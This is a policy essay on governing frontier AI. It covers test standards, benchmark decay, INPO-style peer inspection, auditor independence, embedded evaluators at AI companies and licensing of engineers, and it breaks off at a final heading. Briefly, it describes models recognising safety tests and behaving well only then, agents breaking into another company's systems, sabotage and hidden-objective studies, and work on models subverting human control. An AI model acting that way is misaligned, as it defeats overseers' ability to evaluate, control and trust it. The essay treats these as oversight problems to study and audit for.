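The rule gives no protection if the model can tell when it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass a million trials, and its calculated failure rate would fall towards zero, but testers would not learn how it behaves outside tests. They can make their tests more realistic, draw them from records of real use, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it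 recognises a test. None of these methods is yet reliable enough for a regulator to base a pass mark on it.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must meet it, and that a statistical tool then estimate whether it does. This division is sensible because engineers should not decide by themselves how many deaths are acceptable. The statistical half is much less ready for frontier models. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system, it does not cover deliberate attacks, and its assumption about how a network's confidence scores vary does not always hold for language models.

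### Tests that wear out

An AI test can become useless before a standards committee can adopt it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in March 2025, leading models scored below 10%, and by December the best had passed 50%. Once models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Developers may also train on published questions, deliberately or not, which makes a high score weaker evidence of ability.

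METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long a test will stay useful. If its hardest tasks take people sixteen times as long as those that models can already do, models will reach them after four doublings of the time horizon, or about sixteen months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. The quality management standard took 41 months from request to citation, long enough for about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. Even if progress on real work is slower, any specific questions a committee wrote into a standard would probably be obsolete by the time it was published.

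The standard should therefore specify what a valid test must show and leave the test questions to a technical office that can replace them within weeks. It could require the office to check each test against models of known ability, keep part of it secret, and retire it once several models score above 90%. ASME handles a milder version of this problem with "code cases", short rulings that allow a new material or method before the next full edition covers it.

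### Writing early or waiting for better science

Early standards shape habits while those habits are still easy to change. Companies that record incidents the same way from the start will have comparable data after ten years, and engineers who learn a common test method can check one another's work. But an early standard can also make a mistake hard to correct. If following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the law, it may even protect a careless company, which can answer any complaint by pointing out that it followed the official text.

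ASME's engineers published a code for testing boilers in 1884 and rules for building them 31 years later, in 1915. They were also slow to accept new techniques. California's rules defined fusion welding in 1925, but the first fusion-welded drum certified under ASME's code came in the 1930s, when engineers first X-rayed such drums for hidden flaws. Had they approved welded drums in 1915, they would have been guessing that the welds were sound. But the slow approach also left people in danger, and thousands died in boiler explosions between 1884 and 1915.

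AI standards are needed in less than 31 years, but the order of work is sound. Committees could start now on defining an incident, the records a developer must keep and methods for running a test, all of which will remain useful even if the models change completely. They should add pass marks gradually, as with a regulator's approval requirements, and give each an expiry date so that a bad one lapses without a vote. If the first committee met in 2027, a basic set of reporting and testing standards could be in general use by the mid-2030s. Reliable pass marks for the worst dangers may take longer, and committees cannot speed them up if the science is missing.

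### When a certificate covers only the paperwork

One way to test a standard is to ask whether a certified company could secretly replace its model with a far more dangerous one, keep the same staff, forms and meetings, and get the same result at its next assessment. If it could, the standard measures only paperwork.

The wording of a technical standard often shows that it is weak. Phrases such as "appropriate measures" and "where feasible", with no test or number attached, let a company decide what it has to do. So does a list of controls from which the company may choose. It is also a bad sign if the assessor reads documents for a week and never runs the system, or if a certificate stays valid after the developer has retrained the model.

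Results are harder to fake. Even in 1920, after half a century of improvement, Hartford turned away about three boilers in every thousand inspections. If the only failures under an AI standard after several years are missing signatures, either the industry is remarkably safe or nobody is measuring the danger. Accident records can help show which is true, because certified systems should cause fewer serious incidents than uncertified ones doing similar work.

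## Inspecting and auditing developers

A company can pass its own tests and still be wrong about its model, so outside inspectors have to check it. They need access to the model, the records and the staff, and enough skill to understand what they see. The company needs protection for its trade secrets, or it will withhold them from inspectors. Inspectors should grade their findings, because a company that barely passes a pass-or-fail inspection has no reason to improve, and a bad grade must have consequences for the company. Someone must also check the inspectors, since the public can't tell whether a company passed because it was good or because the inspection was careless.

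In the earlier water-utility example, an auditor who read only the company's test report would miss the danger, as the staff did. To find it, the auditor would need to run new tests with a search engine and software tools attached, and ask engineers what they had not tried.

The auditor would also have to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model shortly before release come too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo holds that the problem arose much too early in development for such tests to catch it. The argument is sound, although Apollo's business is evaluating models and so it gains from wider access.

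### Who inspects and who pays

| | Government inspectors | Licensed private auditors | Industry peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law | A contract, or a law that requires the audit | Terms of membership |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Usually the company under audit | Members, through dues |
| Main strength | Can force a company to comply | Can hire scarce experts quickly | Candid advice from people who do the same job |
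| Usual failure | Too few experts, or capture | Leniency towards a paying client | Protecting the industry's reputation |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour private auditors overseen by governments, which would license them and punish negligent ones. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and they would rather not give one institution all the power over AI oversight. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would do the auditing. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such experts, though few countries have managed it.

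Peer review has been unusually strict in American nuclear power, even though it looks like the weakest of the three because companies have reasons to go easy on one another. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the industry's own inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on. The country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, while a federal inquiry was examining them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a recommendation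 by President Carter's commission on the accident, while Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities incorporated INPO before the commission's final report.

INPO traditionally visited each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spent around two weeks watching people operate and maintain the reactor. They compared what they saw with INPO's written objectives and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 4. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that INPO writes up each serious gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it. Grades can change quickly. Arkansas Nuclear One went from a reported 3 to a 1 in two years, according to the IBEW, the plant workers' union.

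INPO has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan, and it now monitors plants continuously between visits. It sorts plants into four levels of scrutiny. Just under 70% are at the lightest level, and INPO's target is 90% by 2030. That is a questionable target for an inspector to set itself, because INPO could also meet it by grading generously.

INPO cannot fine or close a plant. Its power comes partly from embarrassment, since chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's, and partly from financial pressure. Insurers use INPO's findings in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must also contribute if an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the plant's own insurance, so each company has a financial interest in how well the others maintain their reactors. The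 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls it unusual for an industry to give such a body authority over its own members.

Embarrassment sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner's board acted only after the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO's president told the board that the company's senior managers were to blame, and its two top executives soon left.

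The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) holds it to a higher standard. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a transcript of a conference panel, Michael King of the NRC says that INPO has sometimes noticed a plant's decline before the NRC did. The two bodies exchange information under a written agreement, though INPO's head, Robert Willard, admits that INPO was not very open with the NRC thirteen years before the panel.

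The NRC and INPO are most closely linked on training. The NRC requires proper training programmes and relies on an INPO-run board to accredit them. Five members decide each case, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, and accreditation lasts six years. The NRC reviews the process every year. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement for auditors' qualifications long before it trusted an industry body with anything else.

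### What INPO can take credit for

According to federal energy statistics, American reactors produced 58% of their maximum possible output in both 1979 and 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. A plant that keeps breaking down is usually badly run, though output is not the same as safety.

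Other things changed in those years. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed many new requirements on equipment and training. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. From the late 1990s, deregulation let companies keep more of the profit from a well-run reactor and led skilled operators to buy plants from less skilled ones. In 2012, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages.

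Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. This is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds, because American reactors had run for only about 450 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and have run for about 4,600 since. If the risk never changed and one accident occurred in those 5,050 reactor-years, there was about a 9% chance that it would fall in the first 450. Even that figure overstates the case for improvement, because the "before" period was defined to end with the accident. There have also been close calls. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

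Camacho also cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But the study modelled INPO's effects, so its findings depend on the model's assumptions. INPO can fairly claim to have spread lessons between plants, which nobody did reliably before 1979, and to have helped make training consistent. How much it contributed to the industry's other improvements is unknown.

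Plant output hardly improved in INPO's first six years, so a fair estimate of its lead time is about ten years. INPO had advantages that AI auditors lack, including plants that changed little from year to year and recruits from the nuclear navy.

### The companies that stayed out

In 2026, INPO faced its first large group of companies that had not lived through Three Mile Island. The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a programme to get new reactors running quickly. By April, only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. The new industry as a whole was more receptive. Eleven suppliers had joined, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and begun talks with five others.

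The reasons for staying out were ordinary. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small reactors. Place told Gallier that newcomers worry about protecting their designs. Most have never run a plant, so they have not seen the savings that members get from fewer breakdowns. Jack Devanney, a critic of INPO, blames the institute itself. He says the big utilities that control it have little reason to welcome competitors, and that its dues cost a plant about as much as its liability insurance.

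Newcomers have engaged more with INPO on training, where many of them will have to meet a legal requirement. Peer pressure works best on companies that already belong to the group and have something to lose. It may not influence a start-up in a hurry unless the start-up also faces pressure from a law or an insurer. The NRC is reducing its inspections, citing the industry's strong safety culture as one reason. If it cuts them too far, it will remove some of the pressure that made INPO effective.

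### INPO's conditions and the AI industry

| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for one another's accidents | Yes, by law | No |
| Few enough companies to know one another | Yes, a few dozen utilities at the start | Yes in the United States, but with rivals abroad |
| Little competition over the product | Yes, most had regional monopolies | No |
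| A regulator that can shut a member down | Yes | In the EU since August 2026, but not yet in the United States |

A serious AI accident would probably damage every developer's reputation, but a company might hope to gain a disgraced rival's customers. Congress could create a stronger common interest by making all frontier developers contribute, up to a limit, to the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. The developers would then have a reason to demand inspections of the least careful company.

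Competition is harder to remove. One utility lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain a pump, but an AI developer's rivals most want to know its training methods. Exchanging safety information directly could also break antitrust law, so developers need an intermediary. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, still see a useful role for industry bodies, based on experience in aviation and nuclear power.

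Offshore oil companies tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, said that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation. The commission also advised against placing it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the industry put it there in 2011. An AI version should have its own budget and board, and no lobbyists. Under present conditions it could share incident reports and train auditors, but it should not be the only inspector.

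### How deep an audit should go

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of weights or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It would examine the whole company, including its security and any models it uses only internally.

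Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an outsider can conclude from them, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and consider company-wide risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI, and that the leading companies soon reach the second. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out a level 3 or 4 audit.

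With black-box access, the least intrusive kind, an auditor sends the model prompts and reads its answers. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal workings. For a thorough audit, Brundage and colleagues would add training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to see.

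At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had no more access than ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. For that review, METR received unredacted documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy (METR 2026).

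An accurate audit can be out of date within days because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. A finding about the water-utility attack, for instance, would lapse as soon as the developer gave the model a new tool. Automated checks would run continuously, new releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, less often.

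### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, a government sets outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

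Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, again licensed by the government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over what its customers do with the model. Ball would certify companies rather than models because developers now update models almost weekly. He also thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private ones so that people can compare their methods.

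One objection is that a company will choose the most lenient auditing body it can find, and that these bodies will compete by being lenient. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues measured the problem in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories polluted less.

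Supporters of private regulation reply that the government can prevent leniency by supervising the certifying bodies. It could revoke a careless body's licence and, with it, the legal protection of every developer that body certified, which would give developers a reason to avoid the laxest one. Ball adds that his scheme should be compared with the status quo, in which no one certifies anything. But revoking licences is a slow remedy when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, because a careless body can keep a good record until the catastrophe happens. The outcomes in Hadfield and Clark's proposal are also hard to measure when they concern accidents that have not happened yet.

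The Gujarat results suggest that a more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors at random and pay them from the fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Random assignment will be difficult at first, since only a few organisations can audit a frontier model and some already work for the developers.

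### State laws on auditing

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, which gives auditors about a year to agree on methods. Many of the standards they should test against will not exist by then, so the first audits will probably check whether companies follow their own safety plans. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require similar audits nationwide.

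California has considered two bills on AI auditors, neither of which became law in 2025. SB 813, which resembles Ball's plan, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and revoke those licences. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. The more modest AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register is cheap and gives the state a list of auditors to supervise later, though it does not make them competent. Illinois would benefit from having one before 2028.

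### Evaluators inside the companies

The fastest progress on access has come without legislation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his. Both companies then signed a White House accord that includes outside assessment. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

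Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals, and that the six cannot share what they learn even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in a few agreed categories. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted text. That right matters, given Naam's complaint that redactions removed the most compelling evidence from METR's earlier study of Anthropic's progress.

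Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That makes Accenture a poor choice by Anthropic's own standard. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

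OpenAI followed on 16 November with a programme of embedded assessments by four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests by Transluce staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

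The restrictions on Apollo support his view. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

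Employees also have reason to be cautious. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed will hesitate to tell an evaluator about a failed test.

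Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about development. So far, no evaluator can delay a training run or a release. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and even that is not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

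The companies can also end the arrangement when it suits them. A lawsuit is harder to escape. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which an evaluator inside the company might have prevented. Legislators could combine the advantages of both by giving evaluators a legal right to remain and requiring the company to answer each serious finding in writing before it continues.

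There is still very little evidence on how well AI auditors find problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. A test of one model and four teams is weak evidence, but an auditor of auditors could repeat it every year with new hidden faults and publish how many each auditor found.

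## Building a profession with its own duties

A developer's own engineers will usually learn of a danger before any auditor does. In the water-utility example, an engineer who found the danger would have to decide whether to demand a delay that no manager wants. Belonging to a profession would strengthen the engineer's position, because its members have a duty to the public that an employer cannot cancel.

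Doctors, the familiar example, share a long training, belong to associations, follow a code of conduct and need a licence to practise, which a board can take away. The power to expel matters most, because it makes doctors harder to replace when they refuse a dangerous order. A hospital that loses one doctor this way will struggle to find another who will obey, since anyone who did would be risking their career.

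### How long a profession takes to form

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Wilensky studied the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time, schools open to train them, and they form an association. The association then campaigns for a law to protect the occupation, and a formal code of ethics comes last.

| Stage in the United States | Civil engineering | Public accounting |
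|---|---|---|
| Early university training | 1835, first degrees at Rensselaer | 1900, New York University |
| National association | 1852 | 1887 |
| First state licensing law | 1907, Wyoming | 1896, New York |
| National code of conduct | 1914 | 1917 |

Accountants won their first licensing law before most universities would teach their subject. New York's accountants approached several universities and often met with condescension, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*. Their professional association suspended its first two members in 1917, thirty years after its founding, for knowingly certifying improper balance sheets. It issued its first auditing standard in 1939, after auditors missed $19 million in fictitious assets at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. *The History of Professionalization in U.S. Public Accountancy* (2011) estimates that accountants needed about 130 years to reach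 the top rank of professions.

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped accountants a great deal by requiring companies to have an independent accountant certify their financial statements.

If an association of AI engineers were founded in 2027 and took as long as the accountants did to discipline its first member, it would do so in 2057, just after the medium-term range ends. It could move faster by copying other professions' statutes and codes, but it could not copy the willingness to punish a colleague, which its members would have to develop. Codes also come last in Wilensky's sequence, yet AI already has plenty of them and still has no licence and no association with power over its members.

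### The engineer's licence

In 1907, Wyoming passed the first American law on licensing engineers. Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, drafted it because he wanted clear rules about who could call themselves an engineer, according to Davron's *History of Professional Licensure*. Louisiana, Florida and Illinois followed by 1915. Other states passed laws in response to disasters. The St. Francis Dam in California collapsed in March 1928 and killed more than 400 people, and the state began licensing civil engineers in 1929. In March 1937, a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed about 300 people, most of them children, and Texas passed its licensing law within months. By 1950, every state had a licensing law.

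The usual route to an engineering licence takes at least eight years. A candidate needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience, passing marks in two exams, and recommendations from licensed engineers. The state can fine engineers who work beyond their competence, or take away their licences.

The electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. The main engineering societies did not adopt the present rule, that public safety, health and welfare come first, until the 1970s. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, if a manager overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

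The licence gives that duty some force. In July 1981, two walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A late change to the steel rods had doubled the load on a crucial joint, and the drawings that showed it carried the seal of the engineer in charge. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri revoked his licence and his project engineer's. The licence let the state hold named people responsible, but the seal did not make the walkways safe, because neither man had checked the joint properly.

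Most American engineers do not need a licence. Nearly every state exempts people who work for a company, and among those who prepare designs for state approval, only the person who authorises the design needs a licence. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, but only 10% of electrical engineers. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, suggest that this is because firms hire most engineers and can often judge their skill, whereas patients hire doctors directly and cannot. This reasoning fails for frontier AI. A developer may judge its engineers' work correctly and still release a dangerous model, because strangers would bear most of the harm.

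### Why software engineers have no licence

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing, once seemed likely to help create a licence for software engineers. From 1993 it worked with the IEEE Computer Society to make software engineering a profession. In June 1998, the Texas engineering board voted to license software engineers, and the two societies agreed to help write the first examinations.

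The ACM then changed its mind. In May 1999 its governing council called licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable, and in June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee. The society gave two main reasons in its magazine, Communications of the ACM. First, the only licence available by law was the general one for professional engineers, which required exams in subjects such as fluid mechanics. Second, the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought nobody knew enough to make that promise.

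An ACM task force on safety-critical software unanimously reached the same view. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that examiners typically took three years to update a test, so it would usually be out of date. They also noted that the exemption for company employees would cover virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software. But a law could remove that exemption, so it is a reason to change the licence rather than abandon it.

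Some members thought the ACM had made a mistake. One wrote to the magazine that engineers should above all be accountable to the public. Parnas (2002) argued in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft and medical devices, so the usual reasons for licensing engineers also applied to the people who wrote it.

Texas went ahead, and by May 2002 it had 44 licensed software engineers. There was no software examination yet, but Texas waived the tests for people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree. A national examination followed in 2013. In 2018, NCEES, the council that runs engineering examinations, announced that it would end the test after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five annual sittings, and 19 had registered for the first of the two remaining.

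IEEE-USA InSight notes that one obstacle was the general engineering examination, which candidates had to pass first and many competent programmers had not studied for. The more basic problem was that the licence gave programmers almost no benefit, since they could do the same work without it and no law required companies to obtain a licensed programmer's signature. Accountants had that kind of law after 1933. Anyone designing an AI licence should decide which tasks will legally require a licensed person before writing an examination.

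### Whether codes change what people do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and chose between two options, or "unsure", in each of eleven situations. A random half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code and saw a short version of it. The other half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers in any situation, among either students or professionals.

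One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code of ethics said they would write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it. The groups were small, so the code's effect on the share willing to cheat could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 24-point rise. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Because the comparison group had been told that ethics mattered, the experiment tested only what the code's text added to a general appeal.

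News stories may influence decisions more than codes of ethics do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but training in AI safety could easily include detailed accounts of real failures.

McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

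The experiment shows little about codes that a licensing board enforces, because no participant could lose a licence. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the software but did not go to the authorities. A code alone may not give someone in that position enough reason to risk a job. The choice would be different if staying silent could end the engineer's career.

The best evidence on licences comes from medicine. Law and Kim compared American states between 1880 and 1930 and found that those with stricter medical licensing had lower infant, maternal and appendicitis mortality. Deaths from cancer and diabetes, which doctors of the time could do less about, were no lower, so it is less likely that the stricter states were simply healthier. But the rules that restricted entry most were those that lengthened medical education, so the gain may have come from better training rather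 than from doctors' fear of losing their licences.

### Where AI engineers stand

Nobody needs a personal licence to train, test or release a frontier model. Under the ACM's 2018 code of ethics, which covers machine learning, people should frequently reassess a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, or not deploy it. Taken strictly, that would rule out many releases. But the ACM presents the code as aspirational guidance, and a member it expels can still work for any AI company. The International Association of Privacy Professionals sells a certificate in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, sells one in AI auditing. These could help fill a register of auditors, but neither gives its holder any power over a release.

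Whistleblower protection has advanced further than licensing. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling a manager, the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. In Europe, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

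The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who came across the water-utility attack might have to rely on weaker general laws. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors more broadly, including when the danger they report breaks no law. Even a good law mostly offers compensation after a dismissal, and winning it may take years, so the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October may still deter engineers from speaking up.

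Employees of AI companies have also begun to act together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter. This suggests that many of them feel some responsibility to more than their employer. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing an order, and the signatories have no common rules or power to discipline one another.

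Staff who act together can have power over companies that struggle to replace them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff don't always use that power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. An association with a code, a confidential ethics adviser and a fund for members' legal costs would make collective action less dependent on loyalty to a particular employer. The signatories of the July letter could found one within a year or two, without waiting for legislation.

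### Licensing everyone or only the person who signs

A government could license everyone who does safety-critical work on frontier models. All of them would then have the same duty, so a manager could not get round an engineer who refused a task by giving it to a colleague. Officials would have to decide who needs a licence. Knight and Leveson asked whether a software licence should cover designers, coders, testers, project managers, or even someone who uses a spreadsheet, and the boundary is no clearer for AI. If a law passed in 2028 copied the engineers' eight-year route, the first people to train under it would qualify in 2036.

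The alternative is to license only the person who approves a release, as states do for public works. According to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, the programmer and author Steve McConnell suggested something similar for software, with licences needed only by the 5–10% of engineers who worked on safety-critical systems. For AI, the law could require a named engineer to sign the safety report before a model is released, and before it is first used widely inside the company. Experienced people could qualify under a waiver like the one in Texas, so the rule could take effect within two or three years of the statute.

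A company would be tempted to give the job to whoever is least likely to refuse. The law should therefore require every refusal to go to the regulator with the engineer's reasons, require any replacement to respond to those reasons in writing, and protect the engineer from dismissal for refusing. The signature has become a formality if signatories never ask for changes, if they see the report only on the day of release, or if those who refuse keep leaving the company.

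Very few people would also hold a signatory's licence. NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 new candidates in two successive sittings, and the frontier developers together might not supply that many. Government inspectors and private auditors could take the same qualification, which would give examiners enough candidates and let people move between the three jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the individuals who operate a reactor, examines them on their own plant, and makes them renew after six years. An AI licence could likewise cover one developer's systems, but expire much sooner.

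It is better to start by licensing the people who sign off releases, because few are needed and requiring their approval creates the demand that the software examination lacked. Training and a shared qualification could follow by the mid-2030s. Licensing the whole workforce should wait until there is evidence that the narrower licence changes decisions.

### The case against a licence

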